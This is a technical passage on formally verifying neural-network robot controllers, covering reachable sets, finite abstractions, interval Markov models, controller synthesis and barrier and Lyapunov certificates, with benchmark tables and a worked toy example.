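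### Splitting the set and bounding many steps at once

Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces reduces the overestimate. Cutting [2, 4] into four equal pieces and applying the crude interval calculation to each gives a combined range of [1.2, 2.8] after one step. The uncut interval gives [0.45, 3.55], and the exact answer is [1.45, 2.55]. The pieces are independent, so a computer can process them in parallel. But each coordinate that is split multiplies the number of pieces, so tools usually split only the few coordinates that matter most.

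Another remedy is to avoid intermediate sets. Substituting one step of skill A into the next gives x₂ = 0.25x₀ + 0.75 + 0.5w₀ + w₁, which a tool can bound directly. Eight successive rotations by 45 degrees combine into no rotation, so the wrapping effect disappears. For a neural controller, this means treating k copies of the policy and the physics as one deep network. A backward method such as CROWN must then pass through k copies to bound the state at step k. Bounding every step up to 100 takes at least 5,050 passes through a single copy, while going step by step takes 100.

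Shen and Chou compared bounding ten steps jointly with bounding them one at a time, on a random network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons. The joint method gave slightly smaller sets, and their own step-by-step program was about 100 times faster, though some of that speed may come from the software rather than the method. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) also works step by step and tries to reduce the excess size of the sets by changing the controller.

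### What the tools can prove

Programs that compute the reachable states of closed loops with neural controllers began to appear around 2018. Verisig turned a sigmoid network into a hybrid automaton, a model that combines differential equations with discrete switches, so that existing reachability software could analyse it. Sherlock and ReachNN approximated the network over the current set of states with a polynomial and bounded the error. NNV used star sets, which resemble zonotopes but allow extra linear constraints on the unknowns. A ReLU network maps a star set exactly to a finite collection of star sets.

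ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, now has a category for systems with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same server. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models with CROWN bounds, JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes, and immrax propagates intervals or polytopes.

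The table shows how long each of the first three tools took to complete a proof on selected benchmarks. "Not proved" means that the run was inconclusive or that no result was reported for that tool.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden neurons | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: keep a safe distance | 6 | 100 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
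| Unicycle: reach a goal | 4 | 500 | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Rotating rigid body: avoid a region | 6 | 192 | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Navigation, set-based training | 4 | 128 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor: reach and hold an altitude | 12 | 192 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking: obey a speed limit | 4 | 512 | 40 | not proved | not proved | not proved |
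| Cart-pole: balance a pole | 4 | not stated | 500 | smaller starting set only | not proved | not proved |

Results for the quadrotor depended heavily on the method. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour, while CORA took half a minute. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting ranges of position and velocity were 100 times smaller.

The docking requirement permits higher speeds farther from the target, and nobody proved it for the full starting set. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the requirement being nonlinear. The width of the starting set probably matters too. CORA's computed set grew explosively over time although simulated runs looked stable, and JuliaReach completed the proof in seven seconds when it halved the range of starting velocities. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so the analysis passes through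 the network 500 times. CORA completed this analysis for a starting set with each side cut to 40% of its original length.

Tools also found real failures. An aircraft model with 12 state variables leaves its safe region within seven control periods if every variable starts at the upper end of its range. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each found a violation in under seven seconds. To rule out numerical error, CORA and JuliaReach computed a rigorous enclosure around the failing run. On most benchmarks, CORA searches for a failing run before it attempts a proof.

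One disagreement between the tools comes from the model, not the arithmetic. The other three tools assume that the controller holds each command until its next reading, while immrax assumes that it reacts continuously. For a single pendulum, the three proved that the controller meets its requirement, and immrax found a run that violates it. Both results can be right. Feedback timing is part of the model, and changing it can turn a proved property into a false one. (For the rotating rigid body, the report's table marks immrax's result as a violation but its text describes a proof.)

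These problems are small by the standards of robot learning. No controller has more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and none takes camera images as input. Many starting sets are narrow. For example, the unicycle starts within a square 0.05 wide, and each state variable of the rotating body varies by 0.01. Only one of the 12 models, the unicycle, includes an unknown disturbance force, and that force is tiny. The longest complete proofs cover 50 control steps, while the learned skills of Matoses Gimenez and colleagues last 256.

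Progress since 2025 has been mostly in speed. The benchmarks and the server were the same in both years, and the four tools that returned (NNV did not) solved essentially the same instances. JuliaReach improved most, cutting its time on one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14 and on the cart with the rotating weight from 232 seconds to 66. Two years earlier, the *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* recorded speed-ups of up to ten times among returning tools.

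### Reachable sets on a graphics card

Shen and Chou designed their program, DiffReach, for speed. It allows only linear Taylor models, or linear ones with a few added terms that multiply a state variable by time. With this restriction, the number of coefficients grows with the square of the state dimension, and every operation becomes a matrix calculation that a graphics card can run for many sets in parallel.

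For a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, DiffReach computed the reachable sets for 100 steps in 0.14 seconds. For six quadrotors that pull on each other like masses on springs, with 72 state variables, it took 0.20 seconds. Shen and Chou compared the sets with 100,000 simulated runs and found that the computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as the simulated ones. Sampling can miss extreme cases, so the true overestimate may be smaller.

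A simulated planar arm with ten joints and 40 state variables was harder. Its joint velocities started with an uncertainty of 0.1 radians per second, and the analysis covered one second of motion. The computed range of the arm's tip was 1.8 times as wide as the sampled range in one direction and 2.0 times as wide in the other. Cutting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced these ratios to 1.5 and 1.4, and the computation still took only 0.39 seconds. The remaining excess could make a proof fail for a robot that must reach between objects.

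Long horizons remain the main weakness. With a neural controller flying the quadrotor, the median computed volume was 1.9 times the sampled volume over the standard horizon and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. These medians exclude runs in which the computed set became infinite and so could not provide a guarantee, which happened in 42% of cases. Splitting the roll, pitch and yaw angles into eight pieces in total reduced the long-horizon ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets to 24%.

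### Training a controller with its own reachable sets

The navigation benchmark in the table compares two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other with set-based training. CORA verified the set-trained controller about 180 times faster. CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces for it instead of 640, and JuliaReach and immrax could verify only that controller. The set-trained controller was therefore easier to verify with all four tools, though this is only one pair of controllers on one task.

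Chaudhury and colleagues go further and put the reachable sets of the closed loop into the loss function. At every training step they compute boxes for the whole run with CROWN. If the box at time t has lower corner a_t and upper corner b_t, two of the terms are

L_goal = Σ_t ‖(a_t + b_t)/2 − g‖ and L_vol = Σ_t Π_i (b_t,i − a_t,i)

The first term pulls the centres of the boxes towards the goal g, and the second shrinks their volume. Further terms penalise overlap with obstacles and reward overlap with the goal region. CROWN's bounds are differentiable, so gradient descent can optimise all of these terms.

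They tested this on a simulated unicycle that had to pass two obstacles from a starting position known to within 0.1. A controller with hidden layers of 16, 32 and 16 neurons reached the goal in 24 steps, and its computed sets missed both obstacles. A purely linear controller trained the same way also avoided the obstacles in simulation, but its computed sets did not, so the proof failed. In a separate test, raising the weight on L_vol from 0.05 to 4 made the computed sets much smaller, mainly by making the controller easier to bound, since the vehicle's behaviour hardly changed.

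A simplified drone model with six state variables gave a similar result. The controller had hidden layers of 24, 48 and 24 neurons, and each starting coordinate could vary by 1. The computed sets avoided two obstacles at all 20 steps. The evidence that the drone reaches its goal comes from simulated runs, not a proof. The model advances 0.4 seconds at a time, so the proof covers the drone's position at each step but not between steps.

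The proof of safety comes from a final reachability check on the trained network. A low loss is not enough, because the safety terms are penalties that the optimiser can trade against other terms. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) handle cases where the check fails for part of the starting set by keeping the controller for the starting states where the proof succeeds and training another for the rest. Each controller then has its own entry set, much like a skill.

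Wu and colleagues also train for safety over a few steps first, then gradually lengthen the horizon. As they train, they keep a list of starting states that violated the requirement or came close. On five simulated driving and drone tasks, they proved safety over horizons up to ten times as long as earlier methods could. The controllers also stayed safe well past the proved horizon in simulation tests, but this was not proved. The method assumes that a known ReLU network describes the physics.

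Shen and Chou use a similar loss to train models of the physics as well as controllers. They add λ log(1 + V) to the ordinary prediction or tracking error, where V is the total width of the computed sets over a run. They start with short runs and large uncertainty, then lengthen the runs and shrink the uncertainty, because long runs early in training can produce enormous sets and useless gradients. Over 1,000 random starting sets, the trained networks had much tighter reachable sets and only slightly worse accuracy. The networks were small, with two or three hidden layers of 64 or 96 neurons.

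The same program is fast enough to use while a robot moves. A planner samples many action sequences, computes reachable sets for each, and penalises those whose sets are large or touch an unsafe region. On an industrial arm that pushed a T-shaped object across a table, the planner replanned about ten times per second. In simulation, it succeeded more often under large disturbances than a planner that ignored reachable sets, and performed about the same under small ones. The sets are guaranteed only for the learned model of how the object moves. Contact between objects makes motion change abruptly, and Shen and Chou name it as a remaining difficulty.

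## Finite models of a robot under neural control

A reachable-set proof covers a fixed number of control steps, but many requirements apply for as long as the robot runs, such as a requirement that an office robot keep returning to two offices. A finite abstraction makes such requirements checkable by replacing the closed loop with a graph. Each node stands for a region of the state space, called a cell, and an arrow from cell P to cell Q means that the robot may move from P to Q in one control step. Model checkers developed for hardware and software can then decide whether every path through the graph satisfies a temporal-logic formula.

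For a robot with a neural controller, the procedure is as follows:

1. Cut the state space into cells, usually boxes.
2. Bound the commands that the network can issue anywhere in each cell.
3. Enclose all states that the robot can reach in one step from the cell, given those commands and the permitted disturbances.
4. Draw an arrow to every cell that this enclosure touches.
5. Label each cell with the facts that the requirement mentions, such as "unsafe" or "goal".
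6. Run the model checker.

Step 3 runs one round of the reachability computation described above from every cell. The labels must be conservative, so a cell counts as unsafe if any part of it lies in the unsafe region, but counts as a goal cell only if all of it lies in the goal region. If a formula uses the same fact both with and without "not", the simplest approach is to cut the cells along the boundary of the region where that fact holds.

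### Skill A as a graph

Skill A moves the robot on the interval [1, 4] from x to x' = 0.5x + 0.5 + w, where |w| ≤ 0.05. The interval is divided into six cells of width 0.5. The goal is the cell [1, 1.5], and the skill stops there.

| Cell | Possible next positions | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|
| [3.5, 4] | [2.2, 2.55] | [2, 2.5], [2.5, 3] |
| [3, 3.5] | [1.95, 2.3] | [1.5, 2], [2, 2.5] |
| [2.5, 3] | [1.7, 2.05] | [1.5, 2], [2, 2.5] |
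| [2, 2.5] | [1.45, 1.8] | [1, 1.5], [1.5, 2] |
| [1.5, 2] | [1.2, 1.55] | [1, 1.5], [1.5, 2] |

No arrow leaves [1, 4], so the robot cannot hit a wall at x = 0 before it stops. It is harder to prove that the robot arrives. The cell [1.5, 2] has an arrow to itself, because a robot above 1.9 can still be in the cell one step later. The graph therefore contains a path that stays in [1.5, 2] forever, and a model checker would return it as a counterexample. The real robot cannot follow this path, because if it stays in the cell for one step, it lands in [1.5, 1.55], and its next position is then at most 1.325.

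### The simulation condition and refinement

A proof about the graph carries over to the robot if the two stand in a simulation relation. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, define this as a relation between states and cells, here "x lies in s", with two properties:

- Every state x lies in some cell s.
- If x lies in s and the robot can move from x to x', the graph has an arrow from s to some cell that contains x'.

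That definition covers a robot without disturbances. With disturbances, the arrow must exist for every next state x' that a permitted disturbance w can produce. Applying the condition step by step turns any run of the robot into a path through the graph, so if every path satisfies the formula, every run does too.

The converse fails because a path can join moves that start from different points of the same cell. A robot that starts in [1.5, 2] and stays there for one move arrives at 1.55 or below, but it would have to be above 1.9 to stay for another. Refining the graph by cutting the cell anywhere between 1.55 and 1.9 separates these arrivals from the states that can stay. Cutting at 1.6 gives two new rows.

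| Cell | Possible next positions | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|
| [1.6, 2] | [1.25, 1.55] | [1, 1.5], [1.5, 1.6] |
| [1.5, 1.6] | [1.2, 1.35] | [1, 1.5] |

The self-loop is gone. The proof of arrival starts with the goal cell and repeatedly adds cells whose arrows all lead to cells already in the set. This adds [1.5, 1.6], then [1.6, 2], then [2, 2.5], then both [2.5, 3] and [3, 3.5], and finally [3.5, 4]. The robot therefore arrives within five steps from anywhere in [2, 4]. The reachable sets in the previous section gave a bound of three steps. The graph gives a larger bound because it does not record where in a cell the robot is, so every step has to allow for the worst position in the cell.

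Refinement cannot remove a real counterexample. Suppose the goal were [1, 1.1]. Under a steady push of +0.05, each step halves the robot's distance to 1.1, so a robot that starts at 2 never reaches the goal. Some path in the graph will match this run no matter how fine the cells are.

*NNLander-VeriF* (2022), a framework for aircraft that land by camera, describes a graph whose arrows come from running the network and the aircraft model only at each cell's centre. This saves computation but can miss moves from elsewhere in the cell. For skill A, it would give [3.5, 4] a single arrow, to [2, 2.5], although a robot at 4 can move to 2.55. A proof based on such a graph needs an additional bound on how far the next states from the rest of the cell can be from the centre's next state.

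### Checking a network that steers by laser or camera

Skill A computes its command directly from x. Most robots rely on sensor readings instead, so a proof has to relate the robot's position to what the sensor measures. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry solved this problem in 2018 for a robot guided by LiDAR, a scanner that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of N laser beams. The robot moves among polygonal obstacles in a plane and keeps a fixed heading, as a quadrotor can. Its dynamics are linear, and its controller is a ReLU network.

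As long as a beam hits the same wall, its reading is an affine function of the robot's position. For a beam at angle θ and a vertical wall at horizontal coordinate 5, the reading is (5 − p)/cos θ, where p is the robot's horizontal coordinate. The formula changes only when the beam passes a corner. Sun and colleagues therefore divide the workspace along lines drawn backwards from every corner in every beam direction. Within each region, the mapping from position to scan to command to next position is piecewise linear.

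The method starts with a graph that has every possible arrow between cells and deletes those that a solver can rule out. For cells s and s', the solver looks for a state in s from which the network would move the robot into s'. It proposes an on/off pattern for the neurons and uses convex optimisation to test whether any state fits that pattern. If none does, it extracts a small set of conflicting constraints, which often eliminates many other patterns. Testing groups of target cells together first saves many separate checks.

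The remaining computation finds the unsafe cells:

U₀ = cells that touch an obstacle
U_(k+1) = U_k together with every cell that has an arrow into U_k

Because the graph is finite, the set eventually stops growing. A robot that starts in any cell outside the set avoids the obstacles indefinitely. This early result covered the sensor as well as the network and the motion, but it assumed an exact obstacle map, noise-free readings and no disturbance.

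Camera images have no comparable formula. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) checks a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using images from a wing-mounted camera. Following earlier work, it replaces the camera with a small generator network that produces an 8-by-16-pixel image from the aircraft's position and heading. Two extra inputs represent variation in the surroundings. The combined network depends on two state variables, the distance from the centre line and the heading error. Dividing each into 128 intervals gives 16,384 cells.

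The share of cells from which the aircraft provably stays on the runway depended on how often the controller acts.

| Controller rate | Cells verified |
|---|---|
| 1 per second | 90% |
| 2 per second | 89% |
| 10 per second | 76% |
| 100 per second | 0% |
| Continuous, with a separate method | 84% |

A faster controller normally steers better. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues attribute the decline to error that accumulates at each step. A rough calculation shows how large this error can be. At a taxiing speed of 5 metres per second, the aircraft moves at most 5 cm in a step of a hundredth of a second, while the cells are at least 15 cm wide. Most cells therefore get arrows to themselves and to a neighbour. A path in the model that crosses one cell per step drifts sideways at 15 metres per second or more, at least three times the aircraft's actual speed.

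For the continuous case, they approximated the network around each cell by a linear function plus an error margin, which a reachability tool can treat as a controller that acts continuously. They then used two network verifiers, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, to check the margins. On about 80% of cells the tools timed out or crashed, although α,β-CROWN had up to 12 hours per query. On a few other cells, the tools found outputs about 5% beyond the margin. Widening the margins by 10% reduced the verified share only to 83%, but most of the margins remained unconfirmed, so this figure is not proven. The fixed-rate figures rely on the same kind of margin.

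### Random disturbances and random policies

An ordinary arrow records only that a move is possible. If the disturbance has a known distribution, the arrows can carry probabilities, but these differ between states in the same cell, so each arrow carries an interval. Suppose w is equally likely to be anywhere in [−0.05, 0.05]. In the undivided cell [1.5, 2], a robot at 2 stays in the cell with probability 1/2, and a robot below 1.9 stays with probability 0. The self-loop therefore carries the interval [0, 0.5], and the arrow to the goal carries [0.5, 1].

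An interval Markov decision process generalises this. It has a finite set of states (here, cells), some of them starting states, and a label for each. In state s there are one or more choices j, and each choice assigns an interval [a, b] to every possible next state s'. The actual probabilities may be any numbers within these intervals that add up to 1. The choices make it possible to treat parts of one cell separately. To bound the probability of failure from above, one assumes the worst choice and the worst probabilities at every step:

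V₀(s) = 1 for failure cells and 0 for all others
V_k(s) = max over j and p of Σ p(s') · V_(k−1)(s')

Failure cells keep the value 1 throughout, and V_k(s) bounds the probability of failing within k steps. The worst p is easy to find by assigning every next cell its lowest permitted probability, then distributing the remainder in descending order of V, filling each cell to its upper limit before moving to the next. For example, if three next cells have values 0.9, 0.2 and 0 and intervals [0.1, 0.4], [0.3, 0.7] and [0.2, 0.5], the worst probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the result is 0.44.

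The same recursion bounds the chance that skill A has not reached the goal, if V starts at 1 outside the goal and stays at 0 inside it. From [1.5, 2], the bound halves with each step, to 1/32 after five. The self-loop that prevented the hard guarantee matters little here, because the random disturbance makes a long stay unlikely even in the model.

A finite model can use single probabilities instead of intervals when the only randomness is a fault that is equally likely in every state. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) uses an ordinary Markov decision process for deterministic policies whose commands sometimes fail to take effect. Policies that act at random need intervals because the probability of an action, such as braking, can vary within a cell. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker,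 2022) covers networks that assign a probability to each of two or three actions. Bacci and Parker use mixed-integer programming to bound the network's raw outputs on a cell, then convert these into bounds on the action probabilities. If the bounds for any action differ by more than a threshold, they split the cell, using 1,000 sampled points to choose the cut. They prove that the computed value is an upper bound on the true failure probability from every starting state in the cell.

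The tests covered three simulated tasks and used networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. The table gives the loosest and tightest bounds that different settings produced for the same policy.

| Task | Steps covered | Loosest bound on failure | Tightest bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a ball bouncing, wide range of starts | 20 | 0.63, in 30 minutes | 0, in 33 minutes |
| Keep a distance from the car ahead | 7 | 0.62, in 29 minutes | 0.031, in 152 minutes |
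| Balance a pendulum | 6 | 0.057, in 71 minutes | 0.057, in 69 minutes |

A high bound may thus reflect coarse cells rather than a dangerous policy. For the ball, replacing rectangular cells with eight-sided ones alone lowered the bound from 0.63 to 0. The number of steps was typically the most the method could handle in three hours, most of which was spent building the model. The approach also requires a finite list of actions. A diffusion policy samples from a continuous range, so each arrow would need bounds on the probability that the sampled chunk moves the robot into a given cell.

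### Using a network to guide synthesis

The same kind of graph can produce a controller instead of checking one. In synthesis, the command in each cell is still open, and an algorithm selects it:

W₀ = goal cells
W_(i+1) = goal cells, plus every safe cell in which some command sends all arrows into W_i

From a cell in W_i, the robot reaches the goal within i steps if it uses the selected commands. The result is a table with one or more commands per cell. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks trained for the same task.

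*NNSynth* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021) uses a neural network to speed up this search, though the final controller is always a table. The method trains the network on expert demonstrations, evaluates it at the centre of each cell, and searches only commands close to the network's output. If no satisfactory table results, it trains a new network to imitate the best table, improves that network with more training, and repeats the search.

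For a robot moving in a plane divided into 1,600 cells, with 441 possible commands, the method took 49 seconds, while AMYTISS, an existing synthesis tool, took 108. The speedup was much larger in five dimensions. Controlling the temperature of five rooms took 319 seconds instead of 34,640, and a traffic problem took 368 seconds instead of 23,100.

In *NNSynth*'s finite model, the planar robot reaches its goal without hitting an obstacle with probability 96%, averaged over starting cells. The robot itself may well succeed that often, but the accompanying theorem does not guarantee it. *NNSynth* computes transition probabilities only from cell centres, so the theorem subtracts a margin of λ·H·A·L, where λ is the cell width, H the number of steps, A the area of the state space and L the steepest rate at which the transition density changes. The published settings are λ = 0.5, H = 16 and A =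 400, and the stated noise gives L of about 0.15. The margin is therefore roughly 480, and since a probability cannot exceed 1, subtracting it leaves no useful bound. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would require cells about ten thousand times narrower.

### The number of cells

Dividing each axis into ten cells gives a million cells in six dimensions and 10^12 in twelve, the number of dimensions in a standard quadrotor model. At one millisecond per cell, bounding the network's output on all 10^12 cells would take one processor over 30 years. The transitions between cells add more computation, because in twelve dimensions a small box that straddles one cell boundary on each axis touches 2^12 = 4,096 cells.

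Memory often runs out first. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023), in *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, note that the table of arrows can grow with the square of the number of cells. They train a neural network to reproduce the table, measure its largest error over all entries, and enlarge its outputs by that error, so the compressed graph still contains every original arrow. For the finished controller, they store a second network and a list of the cells where it is wrong. On their benchmarks, this cut memory use by an average factor of about 131,000 during synthesis and 7,000 in the deployed controller. But the first network trains on the complete table, so a computer must still work through every cell.

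Uneven cells can help a great deal, since a robot far from any obstacle seldom needs fine ones. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025), in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, prove that no choice of cells avoids the growth altogether. They treat the graph as a lossy code, like a compressed photograph. The code for a run is its starting cell, and decoding it yields all paths that the graph allows from there. The error D is the mean squared distance per step between the real run and the farthest of those paths, averaged over starting states. For a deterministic system with n state variables and a fixed number of steps, the number of cells N must satisfy

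N ≥ (C/D)^(n/2)

where C depends on the system, the number of steps and the distribution of starting states. Halving the typical distance divides D by four and multiplies this minimum by 2^n, which is 4 for two variables and 4,096 for twelve. The bound seems to be reasonably tight. On a simple chaotic system with one variable, it was about half the error of the best possible partition.

The theorem limits how accurately a graph can follow the robot on average, but a particular proof may need much less accuracy. Seven cells were enough to prove that skill A arrives. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer also give an example in which dimension hardly matters. If a system converges exponentially to a point, the cells can be nested rings around that point, with arrows that lead only inwards. The error over a very long run then depends on the number of rings and not on n. Finding a function whose level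 sets form such rings is difficult. The next section covers certificate functions, which serve this purpose.

### A seven-joint arm in six variables

Choosing a smaller state space can do more than choosing better cells. An arm with seven joints has 14 state variables (seven angles and seven speeds), or 10^14 cells at ten per axis. Narendra, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *CSymPlan*, describe only the position and velocity of the arm's hand, which takes six. A torque controller cancels the known forces on the arm, so that the hand moves almost like a free point mass:

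acceleration = u + error, with the error inside a fixed bound

The synthesis algorithm chooses u for every cell so that the hand reaches a target region without entering an obstacle. Preparing one scene took 290 seconds, 75 to build the graph and 215 to find the controller. At run time, the robot only looks up its cell in a table, which takes about 0.05 milliseconds. A second version keeps the graph but, while the robot moves, recomputes the controller as a depth camera updates the obstacles.

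In simulation with fixed obstacles, the table-based controller completed every trial without a violation. A planner that samples many action sequences succeeded in 95% of trials and violated a safety limit in 4.5%. The second version completed 94% of 150 simulated trials and 27 of 30 on a real Franka arm, again without a violation. In the remaining trials, the robot stopped or ran out of time. Some of these stops were intended, because the robot is meant to stop when no command has a proof. Thirty real trials without a violation would support only the claim that the violation rate is below about 10%, so the case for safety depends mainly on the proof.

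That proof assumes that the arrows cover every motion of the simplified model and that the difference between the commanded and actual acceleration stays within a set bound. Narendra and colleagues estimated this bound from recorded motions and added some allowance. The proof also assumes that the obstacle map matches the room after they enlarge each obstacle by a safety distance, and that this distance covers the size of the hand and tool. It does not cover elbow collisions, self-collision, the hand's orientation or contact with objects. It also does not cover a learned policy, because the synthesis algorithm creates its own controller.

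### Temporal logic and its price

The main reason to accept these drawbacks is that a graph can be checked against many kinds of requirements. For a general formula, the model checker first builds an automaton, a small finite-state machine that follows a run and recognises violations. For the robot that must keep returning to two offices, a violation is a run that visits one of them only finitely often. The checker then pairs every cell with every automaton state and looks for a reachable cycle that the automaton recognises as a violation. If none exists, the robot meets the requirement for unlimited time. For skill A and "eventually goal", the self-loop on [1.5, 2] was such a cycle.

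Complicated formulas can produce very large automata, but short ones usually need only a few states. The taxiing aircraft's 16,384 cells and a four-state automaton give 65,536 pairs, which a computer can search in moments. Bounding the network takes most of the effort, and the bounds remain valid when the formula changes, as long as the cells still fit the new regions. In *CSymPlan*, a new goal in the same workspace requires only the synthesis stage.

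Research on neural controllers has made little use of this range. The studies of the LiDAR robot, the taxiing aircraft and the randomised policies checked safety or convergence, and Narendra and colleagues list temporal logic as future work. For the requirement "reach the goal within 50 steps and hit nothing", a reachable-set tool is usually a better choice than a graph, because it follows only the states the robot can visit. A graph is worth building when the task has recurring or ordered goals and the state has perhaps two to six variables, as with a mobile base or the position of a hand.

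Policies that handle objects usually exceed that size. A seven-joint arm and one loose mug together have 26 state variables, including velocities. Planners for such robots instead use graphs whose nodes are whole skills or subtasks, and each arrow between two skills then needs its own proof.

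## Certificate functions and guarantees without a time limit

Skill A does not resist disturbances when the robot is left of x = 1. Under a steady push of −0.05, a robot that starts at x = 2 drops below 1 at the fourth step, keeps drifting left, and hits the wall at x = 0 at step 24. Exact reachable sets would prove the robot safe for any horizon up to 23 steps, which is too short to include the collision. The graph in the previous section also misses it, because every run there ends in the goal cell [1, 1.5], where the skill stops. Neither proof covers a robot that has to wait in that cell with skill A still running.

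Verifying a policy over a longer horizon still leaves its behavior after that horizon unverified. A guarantee without a time limit needs induction, which requires a property that holds at the start and is preserved by every step of the closed loop.

### Invariant sets

A set S is invariant if, from any state in S, every permitted disturbance leads to another state in S. If S also contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, the robot is safe for as long as it runs. Skill A has no such set for starts in [2, 4], because the run above really does reach the wall. A second neuron repairs it:

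u = −0.5 ReLU(x − 1) + 0.5 ReLU(1 − x)

Now x' − 1 = 0.5(x − 1) + w whether x is above or below 1. If x is in [0.9, 4], the next position is in [0.9, 2.55], so [0.9, 4] is invariant and the repaired robot never touches the wall.

For larger controllers, it is hard to show that one step preserves the set, because the check involves the network and the physics at once. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) separates the two. Its algorithm cuts the candidate set into pieces and uses a network verifier to bound the commands on each piece. It then passes those bounds and the model of the motion to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a formula mixing logic and arithmetic. If a piece fails, the algorithm cuts it again. This took seconds for networks of up to 2 × 1,024 neurons, while a single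 combined check timed out after an hour on every network larger than 2 × 56. The user has to supply the candidate set.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

In several dimensions, it is convenient to describe a set as the region where some function is at most zero. A barrier function B meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x') ≤ 0 for every permitted disturbance.

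For the repaired robot, B(x) = 0.9 − x is a valid certificate function. It proves that the robot never reaches the wall, but not that it reaches the goal.

A Lyapunov function V can prove that a robot reaches its goal. It is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every run. For the repaired robot, take V(x) = |x − 1|. Without disturbance, each step halves V. With disturbance, V(x') ≤ 0.5V(x) + 0.05, so V falls by at least 0.05 whenever it exceeds 0.2. Since V is at most 3 at the start, the robot comes within 0.2 of the goal in at most 56 steps. Applying the inequality step by step lowers this bound to five. This V does not prove safety, because the region V ≤ 3 is [−2, 4], which contains the wall.

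If the motion follows a differential equation, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the third condition on B becomes one on its rate of change. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, use the opposite sign, with B ≥ 0 on the safe side, and require there that

∇B(x)·f(x) + max over u of ∇B(x)·g(x)u + α(B(x)) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary, where B = 0, some command must therefore keep B from falling. A B that satisfies this is a control barrier function. It proves that a safe command exists in every state of the set, but a learned policy may still choose another one, which is why engineers also use these functions to correct a policy's commands at run time.

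### Training a certificate and checking it

Control engineers have usually built Lyapunov functions by hand, often from the energy of the system. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes a way to automate the search by making the certificate itself a neural network:

1. Train the network on sampled states, with a penalty wherever a sample violates one of the conditions.
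2. Ask a solver for any state that violates a condition.
3. If the solver finds one, add it to the training data, often with other states nearby, and train again.
4. If the solver proves that none exists, the network is a valid certificate.

Without step 2 there is no proof. Suppose someone proposes [0.9, 4] as an invariant set for the original skill A. The only states that violate the condition lie between 0.9 and 0.95, which is 1.6% of the interval. A hundred random samples all miss that slice about one time in five. The candidate would then pass every test, even against the worst disturbance, and the robot would still drift into the wall.

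Samples can support a proof if one knows how fast the tested value can change between them. For the repaired robot and the set [0.5, 4], the lowest possible next position changes by at most 0.5 per unit of x. If that position is at least 0.7 at a test point, it is at least 0.5 everywhere within 0.4 of that point, so five well-placed test points cover the whole set.

The loop can waste a lot of time if the quick search for violations misses them. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) compared two searches in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*. The standard search follows gradients from individual states towards violations. When it finds none, an exact solver takes over and may need a long time to find any violations the search missed. Their alternative fits an ensemble of decision trees to sampled states, marks boxes of states that probably contain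 violations, and draws training examples from those boxes. They used mixed-integer programming for the final proof in both cases. The certificates had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

The table gives averages over three random starts. "Coverage" is the share of safe states that the certificate includes, where a state counts as safe if a simulated run from it stays safe for 100 steps.

| Task | State variables | Gradient search: time | Coverage | Box search: time | Coverage |
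|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 219 s | 97% | 108 s | 97% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 5,793 s | 94% | 1,287 s | 95% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 8,326 s | 46% | 1,970 s | 45% |
| Model racing car | 4 | none in 150 min | – | 1,729 s | 62% |
| Three-joint arm | 6 | 7,955 s | 49% | 1,732 s | 70% |

The times varied widely between random starts, but the same search was faster on every task. Plain random sampling did not produce a certificate for the arm within its budget of 5,000 iterations. The cart-pole certificates leave out more than half of the states from which the controller seems to be safe. The proofs also apply only to a ReLU network that approximates the closed loop under one fixed controller, without disturbances.

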